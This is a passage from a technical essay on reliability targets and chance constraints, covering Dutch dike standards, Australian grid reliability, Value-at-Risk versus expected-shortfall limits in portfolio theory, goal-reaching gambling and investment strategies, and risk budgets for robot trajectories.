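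The table shows three of Kind's areas. The efficient standard minimizes the combined cost of dikes and expected flood damage, including deaths and injuries.

| Area | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of a tenfold reduction | Efficient standard (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |
| Near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |

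For these areas, one more nine costs between 0.5% and 1.2% of the damage from a single flood, which is worth paying if a flood is likely enough. Across all areas, Kind found that the efficient standard is about one flood in N years, where N is 38 times the damage from a flood divided by the cost of making floods ten times less likely. Zutphen is small but merits a strict standard because a short stretch of dike protects it. Betuwe would suffer ten times the damage, but its dikes are long and expensive to raise.

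Elsewhere, the next nine costs more than it saves. On the island of Terschelling, a flood in 2050 would cause about €450 million of damage, and the legal standard allowed a 1 in 2,000 chance of flooding each year. Meeting that standard exactly leaves an expected loss of €225,000 a year. Reducing the chance tenfold would save about €200,000 a year but cost €49 million to build, which is equivalent to €2.7 million a year at the 5.5% discount rate that Kind used.

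Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, estimated that applying a stricter standard only where it was worthwhile saved about €7.8 billion compared with the committee's plan, which would have required an estimated €11.5 billion of dike improvements. In 2012 the Dutch government accepted their results as a basis for legislation.

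Whether a dike would fail depended on more than its height. According to Kind, the estimated flood probabilities were on average two to five times higher than the legal standards suggested. One reason was that engineers had underestimated "piping", which can breach a dike at water levels below its design level. There may also be a limit to how far the country can scale up its defences. In September 2026 the Dutch Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for annual spending on all water management, not just dikes, to rise from about €11 billion to more than €22 billion. He also warned that technology alone would not be enough, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*. The official plan, Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026), combines further dike reinforcement with changes in land use.

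### When reliability requires a redesign

Electricity networks in New South Wales had much looser targets, but tightening them could still be expensive. The state set limits on how long and how often the average customer could lose power in a year. Essential Energy, which serves rural areas, planned for an 80% chance of meeting them in any year. If the outage total were normally distributed, going from 80% to 95% would require about twice the safety margin, which is a modest change by the standards of five-nines planning. But the Australian Energy Market Commission's *Review of Distribution Reliability Outcomes and Standards* (2012) reports the company's estimate that reaching 95% would have cost another A$219 million every year, because the company would have had to change the basic design of its rural network.

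The state's rules also required backup equipment. In central Sydney, parts of the network had to keep running after losing any two components, rather than only one, as before. Over the five years to 2014, planned capital spending by the three distributors was 37%, 87% and 116% higher than in the previous period. AEMC could not separate the effect of the reliability rules from that of ageing equipment and growing demand. The *Review of Electricity Distribution Reliability Standards 2020* by IPART, the state's pricing regulator, also attributes the investment only partly to relatively high standards.

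AEMC also compared the cost of further improvements with what customers said reliability was worth to them. Over 15 years, a stricter standard would have added about A$1 billion of capital spending, while the outages it avoided would have cost customers A$306 million. AEMC cautioned that the data for this scenario were less accurate than for its three scenarios with looser standards. In all three, the savings exceeded the cost of the extra outages.

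Backup equipment can add nines very cheaply if failures are independent. If each power line is out of service 1% of the time and one line is enough to supply the district, two lines give four nines and three give six. Each extra line adds two nines at the same price, as with an exponential tail. But if storms bring down all the lines at once for one hour in every 10,000, no number of lines can provide more than four nines. Going further means burying the cables or generating power locally.

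### When extreme targets are cheap

The theorem gives a rough test of whether a stricter target will require a large change in the decision. The table shows, to leading order, how much the decision changes between three and six nines.

| Tail | Stock (r = 1) | Ambulance stations (r = 2) | Investor's stake (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (γ = 2) | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 0.7 |
| Exponential (γ = 1) | × 2 | × 4 | × 0.5 |
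| Power law (γ = 3) | × 10 | × 100 | × 0.1 |
| Power law (γ = 1.5) | × 100 | × 10,000 | × 0.01 |

Meeting an extreme reliability target takes few extra resources when tails are light, added resources work about as well as the first ones did, and there is room to add them. It takes enormous resources when tails are heavy, and still more when added resources have diminishing returns. If the optimizer can meet the target by doing less, it needs no extra resources, but under heavy tails it gives up most of the benefit of acting.

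A large bill also makes other options attractive. Suppose a supplier offers to cover any shortage for a fixed fee equal to the price of 5,000 units. The theorem excludes such an offer because the offer removes the risk at a finite price. With the Pareto demand in the earlier table, the warehouse should refuse the offer at four nines, when it would need 4,109 units of its own stock, and accept it at five, when it would need 9,083. With normal demand it should refuse even at nine nines, because 160 units are enough. Under heavy tails, a stricter target can thus make an optimizer switch to a completely different plan instead of further enlarging its current one.

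## How bad the permitted failures become

A chance constraint doesn't limit the size of failures, so an optimizer may let the permitted ones get worse if doing so frees money to prevent others. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows how this happens for an investor whose probability of ending below a set level of wealth must not exceed α.

### What money costs in a bad year

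The investor starts with wealth W₀ and chooses a final wealth W for each state the economy might be in at the end of the period. The minimum acceptable wealth is the floor, F. The problem is to

maximize E[u(W)] subject to E[mW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

Here u is a utility function that rises less with each extra euro, and m is the price of €1 paid in a given state, divided by that state's probability. If a crash has a probability of 5%, a contract that pays €1 only in a crash would cost 5 cents at fair odds. In practice it costs more, perhaps 12.5 cents, because money is scarce in a crash and many people want protection. At that price, m is 2.5. In good years, m is below 1. Basak and Shapiro assume that the investor can obtain any pattern of payoffs at these prices by trading stocks and bonds.

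The table shows an example with five states. The investor has €100, a floor of €80 and logarithmic utility, and the interest rate is zero.

| State | Probability | m | No limit | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 0.75 | 133.3 | 131.9 | 127.4 | 119.2 |
| Ordinary | 25% | 1.00 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 95.6 | 89.4 |
| Recession | 5% | 1.50 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Slump | 5% | 2.00 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
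| Crash | 5% | 2.50 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 38.2 | 80.0 |

With no limit on the probability of failure, an investor with logarithmic utility spends €5 of the budget on each 5% state and ends below the floor 15% of the time. Lowering this to 10% requires raising the payoff in one of the three bad states to €80, which takes another €1 for the recession, €3 for the slump or €5 for the crash. Each reduces the probability of failure by the same amount, so the investor insures the recession, which is the cheapest. At α = 5% the investor also insures the slump, and the crash stays uninsured until α reaches zero.

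### The general solution

With a continuous range of states, the best final wealth has three parts:

- W = I(ym) in good states, where m < m₁
- W = F in middling states, where m₁ ≤ m < m₂
- W = I(ym) in the worst states, where m ≥ m₂

The function I gives the wealth at which one more euro adds a given amount of utility. For logarithmic utility, I(ym) = 1/(ym). The number y is set so that the whole plan costs W₀, and it rises as the limit gets stricter. The lower threshold, m₁, is the price at which I(ym) falls to the floor, and the upper threshold, m₂, is the price that m exceeds with probability α.

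Basak and Shapiro's proof shows why the worst states are the ones left out. In each state, the investor in effect maximizes

u(W) − ymW + b if W ≥ F, and u(W) − ymW otherwise

The bonus b for reaching the floor is the same in every state because the constraint counts every success equally. The cost of reaching the floor rises with m and equals the bonus at m₂. Beyond that point, the investor lets wealth fall below the floor. Because the constraint treats all shortfalls the same, final wealth drops from F to I(ym₂), and no state has a final wealth between those two levels.

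The threshold m₂ depends only on α and the distribution of prices, so investors with the same α leave exactly the same states uninsured, whatever their wealth or risk aversion. If many firms in such a market have the same α, they all fail at the same time.

### Fewer failures, larger losses

In the five-state example, tightening α raises one measure of loss and lowers another. Loss here means the amount by which final wealth falls short of €80.

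| | No limit | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per failure | 27.8 | 35.5 | 41.8 | No failures |
| Expected loss over all states | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

Most of the rise in the average loss per failure comes from eliminating the milder failures. The crash was already going to cost €40, so once it is the only failure left, the average must be at least that high. The remaining €1.80 is a real increase in the crash loss, because insuring the recession and the slump takes money from every other state.

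Basak and Shapiro proved that, for a standard family of utility functions and lognormal prices, expected extreme losses are at least as large with the limit as without it. They measured these losses from I(ym₂), the wealth at which the uninsured states begin, rather than from the floor. In the example, tightening α to 5% halves the expected loss below €80, but wealth can now fall below €40, which never happens without a limit. Whether the limit has reduced risk depends on which loss matters more. A bank's shareholders may care mostly about the expected loss below €80, while the people who would have to rescue the bank may care more about losses below €40.

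The next table applies their formula to reliability targets with many nines. It uses their one-year market, with 5% interest and a reward of 0.4 for each unit of risk, and an investor with logarithmic utility who starts with €100 and has a floor of €90. Without a chance constraint, this investor ends below the floor in 28% of years.

| Reliability | Average wealth after a failure | Average wealth in the same states with no limit | Expected loss over all states |
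|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €55 | €57 | €3.5 |
| 99% | €35 | €40 | €0.55 |
| 99.9% | €26 | €30 | €0.064 |
| 99.999% | €17 | €19 | €0.0007 |

At five nines, a failure costs the investor most of the original €100. As α approaches zero, the expected loss falls smoothly to zero, but the wealth left after a failure keeps shrinking toward zero because the investor leaves uninsured only the states in which money is extremely expensive. At exactly α = 0, the investor insures these states too and always ends with at least €90.

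The limit itself causes only a small part of this. It reduces wealth in the uninsured states by 3% at one nine, by 11% at two nines, and by no more than 13% however strict it becomes. A fully insured investor pays the largest premium, so y can't exceed its value at α = 0. In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the uninsured states were 1% to 10% larger than with no limit.

### A limit on expected losses

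As an alternative, Basak and Shapiro limit the size of losses as well as their frequency:

E[m × max(0, F − W)] ≤ ε

The left side is today's cost of insuring every loss below the floor. Every euro of loss now counts toward the limit, with more weight in states where money is expensive. The investor therefore has no reason to leave those states uninsured and keeps some insurance in all of them. Wealth in the worst states ends up higher than it would with no limit, whereas under the chance constraint it ends up lower.

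In the five-state example, the plan for α = 5% has uninsured losses worth €5.22 today. If ε equals that amount, the investor's wealth in the good, ordinary and recession states doesn't change. The only difference is in how the plan divides the losses:

| | Chance constraint (α = 5%) | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in a slump | 80.0 | 63.9 |
| Wealth in a crash | 38.2 | 51.1 |
| Probability of failure | 5% | 10% |
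| Average loss per failure | 41.8 | 22.5 |

Under the less reliable plan, the investor fails twice as often but loses about half as much each time. Someone who compared the two plans by reliability alone would choose the one that loses more when it fails.

Basak and Shapiro compared losses under a chance constraint with losses under a limit on expected losses, in the states that the chance constraint leaves uninsured. They found that losses under the chance constraint are two to ten times larger in many realistic cases. But the highest ratios come from comparing a loose chance constraint with a strict limit on expected losses, so part of the gap reflects strictness rather than the type of rule. For a logarithmic investor with a three-month horizon, some of their cases allow roughly the same total loss under both rules. In those cases, the ratio is about 1.3 at α = 5%, 1.6 at 2.5% and 2.0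 at 1%. The advantage of limiting expected losses is therefore smaller than the two-to-ten range implies, but it grows as the reliability target tightens.

### Markets that can jump

Prices in Basak and Shapiro's model move continuously, so the investor can trade while a crash unfolds. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) adds sudden jumps in the stock price and lets the investor hedge them with options. If other investors are willing to pay extra for this protection, money in the worst states becomes more expensive and the distribution of m has a heavier upper tail.

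Zhang and colleagues found that the investor moves closer to full insurance when jumps are priced, and they took this as a sign that jumps alleviate the problem. With α = 1% and one jump a year on average, pricing the jumps as if they came twice as often raises the threshold m₂ from 2.23 to 5.98, so the investor insures states with much higher prices. But the uninsured states still have a total probability of 1%, and their results imply that the limit leaves a logarithmic investor with 25% less wealth in those states than having no limit would, compared with 11% less in the model without priced jumps.

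The danger of mistaken assumptions is clearer in their model. An investor who ignored the jumps would use the old threshold of 2.23 and leave every state above it uninsured. In the market just described, those states have a probability of about 7.5%, so a plan designed for 99% reliability would be about 92.5% reliable.

Zhang and colleagues also solved a version of the expected-loss limit without the price weights, E[max(0, F − W)] ≤ δ. A euro of loss counts equally wherever it occurs, so the investor insures more where insurance is cheap and less where it is most expensive. In their example without priced jumps, this investor does better in almost every bad state than an investor with no limit. The investor does worse in states with a probability of very roughly one in ten million, so limiting the average loss can still leave the same problem further out in the tail.

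### Checking the limit more than once

In Basak and Shapiro's main model, the limit applies only at the end of the period. If the market falls so far that reaching the floor is in doubt, the investor buys more stock to try to get back above it. With their one-year figures and α = 1%, the share of wealth this investor holds in stock halfway through the year can reach about 1.75 times that of an investor with no limit. A stricter α makes the difference larger.

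Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, objected that real trading desks recalculate their VaR continually. In their model, the trader must satisfy the limit at every moment, based on current holdings. This always keeps the trader's exposure lower than it would be without a limit and makes extreme losses less likely. The trader can't gamble to recover from a loss, because buying more stock would breach the limit immediately. They also found that any limit on the average loss in the tail has an equivalent VaR limit. If the shape of the distribution is fixed over a short period, both rules cap the amount of risk the trader holds.

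Checking the VaR limit repeatedly can remove Basak and Shapiro's perverse result without abandoning VaR, but this depends on how the checks work. Basak and Shapiro state that when the limit applies at repeated dates, the optimal policy keeps the structure it has with a single limit. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, a thesis that adds one intermediate check, finds that both VaR and expected-loss limits control risk better than their one-off versions, but the expected-loss limit still does better in the tail. Frequent checks help most when a large loss builds up gradually, and do little about a loss that arrives in a single jump between two checks.

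### When many investors have the same limit

The investor in these examples is too small to move prices. If a large part of the market follows the same rule, its trades move prices for everyone. Basak and Shapiro found that VaR limits make prices less volatile in rising markets and more volatile in falling ones.

*The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, 2002) reached a more favourable conclusion. It modelled a market in which half the investors had a VaR limit. The limit usually reduced volatility and made large losses less common. With a floor at 95% of initial wealth, however, market losses greater than 25% were more likely under a loose limit of α = 5% than with no limits.

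A stricter α mostly solved that problem, because investors abandoned fewer states. Raising the floor had the opposite effect. With α = 1% and a floor at 99% of initial wealth, losses of more than 30% became more likely than in an unregulated market. Keeping wealth above such a high floor is expensive, and investors who fall below it take large risks to get back. A regulator can make a target stricter by permitting fewer failures or by raising the standard for success, but in this model only the first makes market crashes rarer.

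### When the decision-maker does not bear the loss

The investor considered so far dislikes every loss, including those the constraint ignores, and so keeps some wealth even in the uninsured states. A company with limited liability may have no such reason to do so. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) studies a firm that maximizes the utility of what remains for shareholders after it has paid its debts. When the firm is insolvent, any money left goes to the creditors, so the firm plans to have nothing in those states and uses the savings to increase profits in other states.

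A VaR limit reduces how often such a firm defaults, but its creditors still receive nothing when it does. Chen and colleagues found that a limit on expected losses leads to the same plan. Because creditors lose everything in every default, the only way to reduce expected losses is to default less often, so the limit works like a cap on the probability of default. Basak and Shapiro's proposed remedy therefore relies partly on the investor's own dislike of large losses.

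Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, let wealth become negative without limit. They consider traders who hardly care about further losses once their losses are large, perhaps because the worst that can happen to them personally is losing their job. They prove that limiting the average loss in the tail may not reduce such a trader's attainable utility at all.

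The trader does this by selling insurance against very rare disasters. Suppose a trader promises to pay €1 million if a one-in-a-million event occurs. The expected cost is €1, and buyers will pay 100 times that, or €100. The possible payout adds €40 to the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, but the trader receives the €100 in every case, so the measured risk falls. The trader can therefore sell more of these promises without reaching the limit.

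With a limit on the worst 2.5% of outcomes, this strategy requires a state price above 40. In Basak and Shapiro's one-year market, prices that high have a probability below 10⁻²⁰, and no real trader could sell unlimited promises to pay in such states. The theorem matters more where disaster insurance is expensive at realistic probabilities and the seller can't be made to pay in full. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit based on a second utility function, which gives increasing weight to larger losses, can restrain these traders.

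### From VaR to expected shortfall in bank regulation

Bank regulators have moved in the direction that Basak and Shapiro suggested. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision, and its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in the rules for banks' trading risks. In a second consultation, the committee explained that expected shortfall would better capture tail risk. The standard published by the BIS now requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level.

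The older rule used VaR at 99%. Regulators raised α from 1% to 2.5% when they switched to expected shortfall, which takes into account the size of losses beyond the threshold. For a normal distribution, the change makes almost no difference, because the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean loss and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the figures are 2.62 and 2.91. The new measure therefore requires about 11% more capital for the heavier tail, although its nominal confidence level is lower.

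Expected shortfall can still obscure extreme losses because it is an average. Two portfolios can have the same average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases even if one would lose a moderate amount in all of them and the other would be ruined in a few. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (2)*, concluded that expected shortfall avoids overlooking tail risk under more lenient conditions than VaR does, but not under all conditions.

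## Maximizing the probability of reaching a goal

A probability maximizer pursues every increase in the chance of success, whereas a planner with a chance constraint can stop once it reaches the required probability. Mathematicians have studied this objective since the 1960s, first for gamblers and then for investors. The best strategy can be extremely cautious or extremely reckless, depending on the odds, the time left and the distance to the goal.

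### Bold and timid play

In a 1965 book, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed a game in which a gambler makes even-money bets until reaching a fixed goal or going broke. Every bet wins with the same probability, p, and the gambler chooses only how much to stake. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, an introduction named after the book, compares two opposite strategies. In bold play, the gambler stakes everything each time, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. In timid play, the gambler always makes the smallest bet the casino accepts.

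Suppose the gambler has €2 and needs €8. A bold gambler stakes €2 and then, after a win, €4, so the chance of success is p². For a constant stake, Siegrist gives

success probability = ((q/p)ⁿ − 1) / ((q/p)ᴺ − 1)

where q = 1 − p, and n and N are the starting money and the goal, both counted in stakes. The results for a bad game and a good one are:

| Stake | Bets win 40% of the time | Bets win 60% of the time |
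|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 16.0% | 36.0% |
| €2 each time | 12.3% | 41.5% |
| €1 each time | 5.1% | 57.8% |
| 50 cents each time | 0.6% | 80.4% |
| 10 cents each time | About 3 in 100 billion | 99.97% |

The difference comes from the total amount the gambler stakes. In the bad game, each euro staked loses 20 cents on average. The gambler ends with either €8 or nothing, so the chance of success is the initial €2 minus the average loss, all divided by €8. A bold gambler stakes an average of €3.60 in total, while one who bets €1 at a time stakes €7.97 and therefore loses more. In the good game, each euro staked gains 20 cents on average, so the gambler should stake as much as possible in total. Small bets achieve this because they make early ruin unlikely. At exactly even odds, the average gain is zero and the chance of success is 25% with either strategy.

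Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when p is below one half. When p is above one half and bets must be in whole units, staking one unit each time is optimal. In *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Schweinsberg (2018) credits this result to Sheldon Ross. If the casino instead accepts arbitrarily small bets, the best attainable chance of success is 1 from any starting sum, according to *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable*. In the example, 5-cent bets cut the chance of failure to about 1 in 11 million.

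This reliability takes time. With 10-cent bets, the good game lasts about 300 rounds on average. In *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2014) consider a gambler who wants to turn $100 into $200 when bets win 60% of the time. Staking all $100 on one bet succeeds 60% of the time. Betting $1 at a time almost never fails but takes about 500 rounds. Staking about a tenth of the current money each time succeeds with probability 99.988% in about 45 rounds, so a gambler who can accept one failure in 8,000 needs only about a tenth as many rounds.

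A deadline can make bold play the best strategy even in a good game. Let V(i, T) be the best chance of success with i euros and T rounds left. Ekhad and Zeilberger calculate it backwards from the deadline:

V(i, T) = max over stakes s of { p V(i + s, T − 1) + (1 − p) V(i − s, T − 1) }

The gambler who has €2, needs €8 and can bet only whole euros has at best a 57.8% chance of succeeding in the good game without a deadline. With five rounds left, the best chance is 40.6%, and the best first bet is €1. With two rounds left, the gambler can succeed only by betting everything both times, which works 36% of the time.

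Betting as much as possible, known as bold play, isn't always optimal in an unfavourable game if the casino caps each bet. Suppose the goal is €100, the cap is €30 and the gambler has €49. If the gambler bets €30 and loses, the remaining €19 can grow to only €98 with three wins. If the gambler bets €29 and loses, the remaining €20 can reach €100 with three wins. When wins are rare enough, needing one fewer win after a loss outweighs any other difference between the bets, so €29 is the better bet. Schweinsberg proved that if the cap is an irrational fraction of the goal, bold play is not optimal at any unfavourable odds.

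### An investor with a deadline

Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved the corresponding problem for an investor who can trade continuously between stocks and a risk-free asset. Let w be the investor's wealth, and b the sum that would grow into the goal by the deadline without any risk. The time left is T − t years. The reward for risk, θ, is the stock's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly return. The highest attainable chance of success is

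Φ( Φ⁻¹(w/b) + θ√(T − t) )

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The formula follows from four steps:

1. Wealth short of the goal counts for nothing, and wealth beyond it adds nothing. In each possible state of the market, the investor therefore aims to end with either the exact goal or zero.
2. The investor can't afford the goal in every state, and so buys it in the states where it costs least relative to their probability. In Browne's market, these are the states in which the stock ends above some level K.
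3. A contract that pays the goal if the stock ends above K costs b × Φ(d), where d depends on K. It pays out with probability Φ(d + θ√(T − t)).
4. Spending all of w on this contract means that d = Φ⁻¹(w/b), which gives the formula.

Traders call such a contract a digital option. The investor can buy one or reproduce its payoff by trading the stock. An investor with a VaR limit also leaves the most expensive states uninsured. However, that investor keeps some wealth in those states, while a probability maximizer keeps none.

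With a single stock, neither K nor the trading strategy depends on the stock's average return. Krabichler and Wunsch (2023) point out in *Hedging goals* that this is useful because average returns are very hard to estimate. An investor who is too optimistic about the stock still follows the right strategy, but overestimates its chance of success.

### How much wealth near-certainty requires

Solving the formula for w gives the starting wealth needed for a chosen chance of success. The next table assumes b = €100, θ = 0.5 and one year to go. The last column shows the stock position at the start, for a stock whose yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%.

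| Chance of success | Starting wealth | Stock held, relative to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €3.74 | 10.9 times |
| 50% | €30.85 | 5.7 times |
| 90% | €78.28 | 1.9 times |
| 99% | €96.61 | 39% |
| 99.9% | €99.52 | 7% |
| 99.999% | €99.992 | 0.2% |

In this model, to have a 99.999% chance of reaching the €100 goal, an investor must already have all but 0.8 cents of it. The investors who borrow the most are those who will probably fail, and one with a 10% chance of success borrows nearly ten times their own wealth to buy stock.

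More time can make up for less wealth, as it does for the timid gambler. An investor with 78.28% of b could also have a 99.999% chance of success, but would need about 48.5 years instead of one.

With €78.28, an investor has no one-year plan that meets a 99.999% reliability target, so the chance-constrained problem has no solution and the target would not push the investor into heavy borrowing. Maximizing the probability still gives a best plan, which is to borrow and accept a 90% chance of success. Someone who wants to avoid reckless plans could require a minimum chance of success and specify a safe default if no plan reaches it.

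The plan with a 90% chance of success also has a 10% chance of losing everything. In an example from Krabichler and Wunsch, an investor starts with two thirds of the goal, the stock returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the risk-free rate is zero. The chance of total loss is about 25%, which they consider too high for most practical uses.

Once wealth reaches b, the investor puts everything into the risk-free asset and stops trading. This assumes that a completely safe asset exists. If every asset carried some risk, an investor with money to spare would keep spending it on more protection, just as the warehouse keeps buying stock until its budget runs out.

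### Why leverage explodes near the deadline

Nielsen (2013), in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule*, writes Browne's strategy in a compact form. The value of the stock position, as a multiple of wealth, is

φ(ν) / ( σ√(T − t) × Φ(ν) ), with ν = Φ⁻¹(w/b)

where σ is the standard deviation of the stock's yearly return and φ is the normal density. For σ = 20%, the formula gives these multiples:

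| Wealth as a share of b | One year left | One month left | One trading day left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 13.8 | 63 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| 99% | 0.13 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

The stock's typical move shrinks with the square root of the time left, T − t, to about 1.3% over the last day, but the gap to the goal does not shrink with it. To keep a reasonable chance of closing the gap, the investor must hold a position that grows in proportion to 1/√(T − t). If the investor is still short of the goal as the deadline approaches, the required position grows without limit.

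With unlimited borrowing and θ = 0.5, an investor who has half of b and follows the strategy succeeds 69% of the time with a year left and 51% of the time with a day left. Over one day, the stock's average return hardly matters, so the investment is nearly a fair bet and the chance of success is close to w/b. In the same way, a gambler at even odds who has €2 of the €8 succeeds a quarter of the time.

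No lender offers such credit. Nielsen notes that with any finite cap on leverage, an investor who is still short of the goal sees the chance of success fall to zero at the deadline. Suppose the investor has 90% of b with one day left. Browne's strategy succeeds 90.5% of the time, but an investor who can hold stock worth at most twice their wealth, and holds that much all day, succeeds about once in 32,000 tries.

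A cap on leverage also matters long before the deadline. With unlimited borrowing, the investor with €78.28 and a year to go has a 90% chance of reaching the goal. If the investor can't borrow and holds only stock until the goal is reached, the chance is about 34%. The cap prevents the most extreme positions but makes failure much more likely for anyone who depended on them.

### Counting the size of the miss

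A probability maximizer treats missing the goal by one cent and losing everything as equally bad. Krabichler and Wunsch illustrate this with an investor whose bank account will end just short of the goal. The only alternative is a start-up that will either multiply the money by about 2.7 or lose most of it. If the gap is 0.1%, investing 0.06% of the money in the start-up is enough to reach the goal if it succeeds. Investing all of the money gives the same chance of reaching the goal, so a probability maximizer has no reason to choose the smaller gamble.

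Krabichler and Wunsch prove that, for a fixed goal, the natural correction of minimizing the average shortfall instead leads to the same strategy. In any given state, every euro up to the goal costs the same and reduces the average shortfall by the same amount. The investor therefore still funds the cheapest states up to the goal before putting anything into the others.

The strategy changes only if large misses count more than proportionally. Krabichler and Wunsch raise the shortfall to a power k and minimize its average. They apply this to an investor who starts with 70 and wants 100 in ten years. The risk-free rate is 1%, and the stock returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 30%. With continuous trading and no costs, the results are:

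| Penalty | Chance of reaching 100 | Average final wealth | Final wealth at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (same as maximizing probability) | 93% | 93.2 | 0 |
| k = 1.5 | 0% | 88.5 | 49.6 |
| k = 5 | 0% | 80.2 | 73.6 |

When k is above 1, the investor never reaches 100. Eliminating the last small part of a shortfall barely reduces the penalty, so the investor uses the money to reduce larger losses. The strategy with k = 5 therefore has a success rate of zero, but it ends with at least 73.6 in 95% of cases.

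The 93% figure also depends on continuous trading without costs. When Krabichler and Wunsch simulated the k = 1 strategy with weekly trading, it reached the goal only 47% of the time, although average final wealth stayed at 93.2. Many of the additional failures were near misses. With trading costs of 0.5%, the success rate fell to 1%. A neural network they trained to reduce the average shortfall under these costs reached the goal 36% of the time.

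An investor can also set a floor by putting enough into the risk-free asset to guarantee a minimum and taking risk only with the rest. Browne proposed this for professional fund managers, and Krabichler and Wunsch adapt it to investors with a goal. In the one-year example with θ = 0.5, guaranteeing half of the €100 goal reduces the chance of success from 90% to 75% for an investor with €78.28. Restoring the 90% chance would take €89.14. At a 99.999% target, the floor requires almost no extra money, because the investor already has nearly all of the €100.

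### Reaching the goal early

Browne's investor doesn't care when success comes, as long as it comes before the deadline. Liang, Strub and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal*, study an investor who wants to succeed as soon as possible. In the simplest version there is no deadline, the goal is fixed and the risk-free rate is zero. The value of success falls at a constant rate, δ, for each year of delay. If the stock returns μ on average, the best stock position, as a multiple of wealth, is

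μ/σ² + 2δ/μ

The second term comes from impatience, and it grows as the stock's expected return μ falls. With σ = 35% and δ = 10%, the investor holds 3.0 times their wealth in stock if μ is 9%, and 4.4 times if μ is only 5%. Even if the stock were extremely volatile, the investor with μ = 9% would still hold more than 2.2 times their wealth in it, because keeping the money safe would guarantee never reaching the goal.

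Impatience also reduces the chance of ever succeeding. A perfectly patient investor (δ = 0) would hold 73% of their wealth in the stock with μ = 9% and, in this model, would eventually reach any goal with certainty. The formula implies that the impatient investor, starting with 60% of the goal, has only a 77% chance of ever reaching it. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with a ten-year deadline, where more impatient investors were more likely to succeed within two years but also more likely to miss the deadline and end with very little.

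The result depends on how the market behaves. When Liang and colleagues assumed that a fall in the stock price also signals lower future returns, investors who were more impatient took less risk, because a loss would reduce both their wealth and their chances of recovering it.

Liang and colleagues' version with a deadline also gives the investor some credit for reaching part of the goal, which removes the last-minute gamble. Close to the deadline, an investor with 60% of the goal has little hope of reaching it and starts to protect the partial success. With one of the tested utility functions, this investor holds about 61% of their wealth in stock. Under Browne's formula, the same investor would hold 29 times their wealth in stock with one day left.

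## Reliability over many steps: risk budgets, halting and deliberate violation

A robot or an aircraft can fail at any moment, so its reliability target has to cover its whole trajectory (the sequence of states it passes through), whereas an investor with a year-end goal only has to meet it on the last day. The controller, the program that chooses each of the machine's actions, can also react along the way. It may halt when every plan looks too risky, or stop avoiding further failures after the first one.

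### Splitting one target into many

A joint chance constraint on a trajectory of N steps is

P(the system is in a safe state at every step from 1 to N) ≥ 1 − α

As with the ten depots, a limit on each step separately is much weaker than a joint limit on all the steps together. A robot that gets through each of 1,000 independent steps with probability 99.9% has only a 37% chance of staying safe throughout. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe over an infinite number of steps is zero, so a joint target needs to cover a finite number of steps.

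The joint probability is hard to compute, so many planners use Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(failure at any step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step N)

The planner can treat α as a risk budget and divide it among the steps, which ensures that the whole trajectory meets the target. A budget of 0.001 split equally over 1,000 steps leaves one in a million for each, so 99.9% reliability for the trajectory requires 99.9999% at every step. This stricter target increases the safety margin only modestly if errors are normal, but about tenfold if they follow a power law with γ = 3.

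In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) worked out how much of the budget this method can waste. If failures at different steps never coincide, the sum is exact and none of the budget is wasted. If they always coincide, the true failure probability is α/N, so the plan in the example would fail once in a million trips instead of once in a thousand. If the steps are independent, the true failure probability is 0.0009995, so almost none of the budget is wasted.

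Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be near the favourable end, since a collision at one step doesn't usually imply a collision at others. This argument is less convincing when the steps are short. If a robot checks its position 20 times a second and is touching a wall now, it will probably still be touching it at the next check. Doubling the number of checks halves each one's share of the risk budget, even though the trip is no more dangerous.

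### Spending the budget where it saves most

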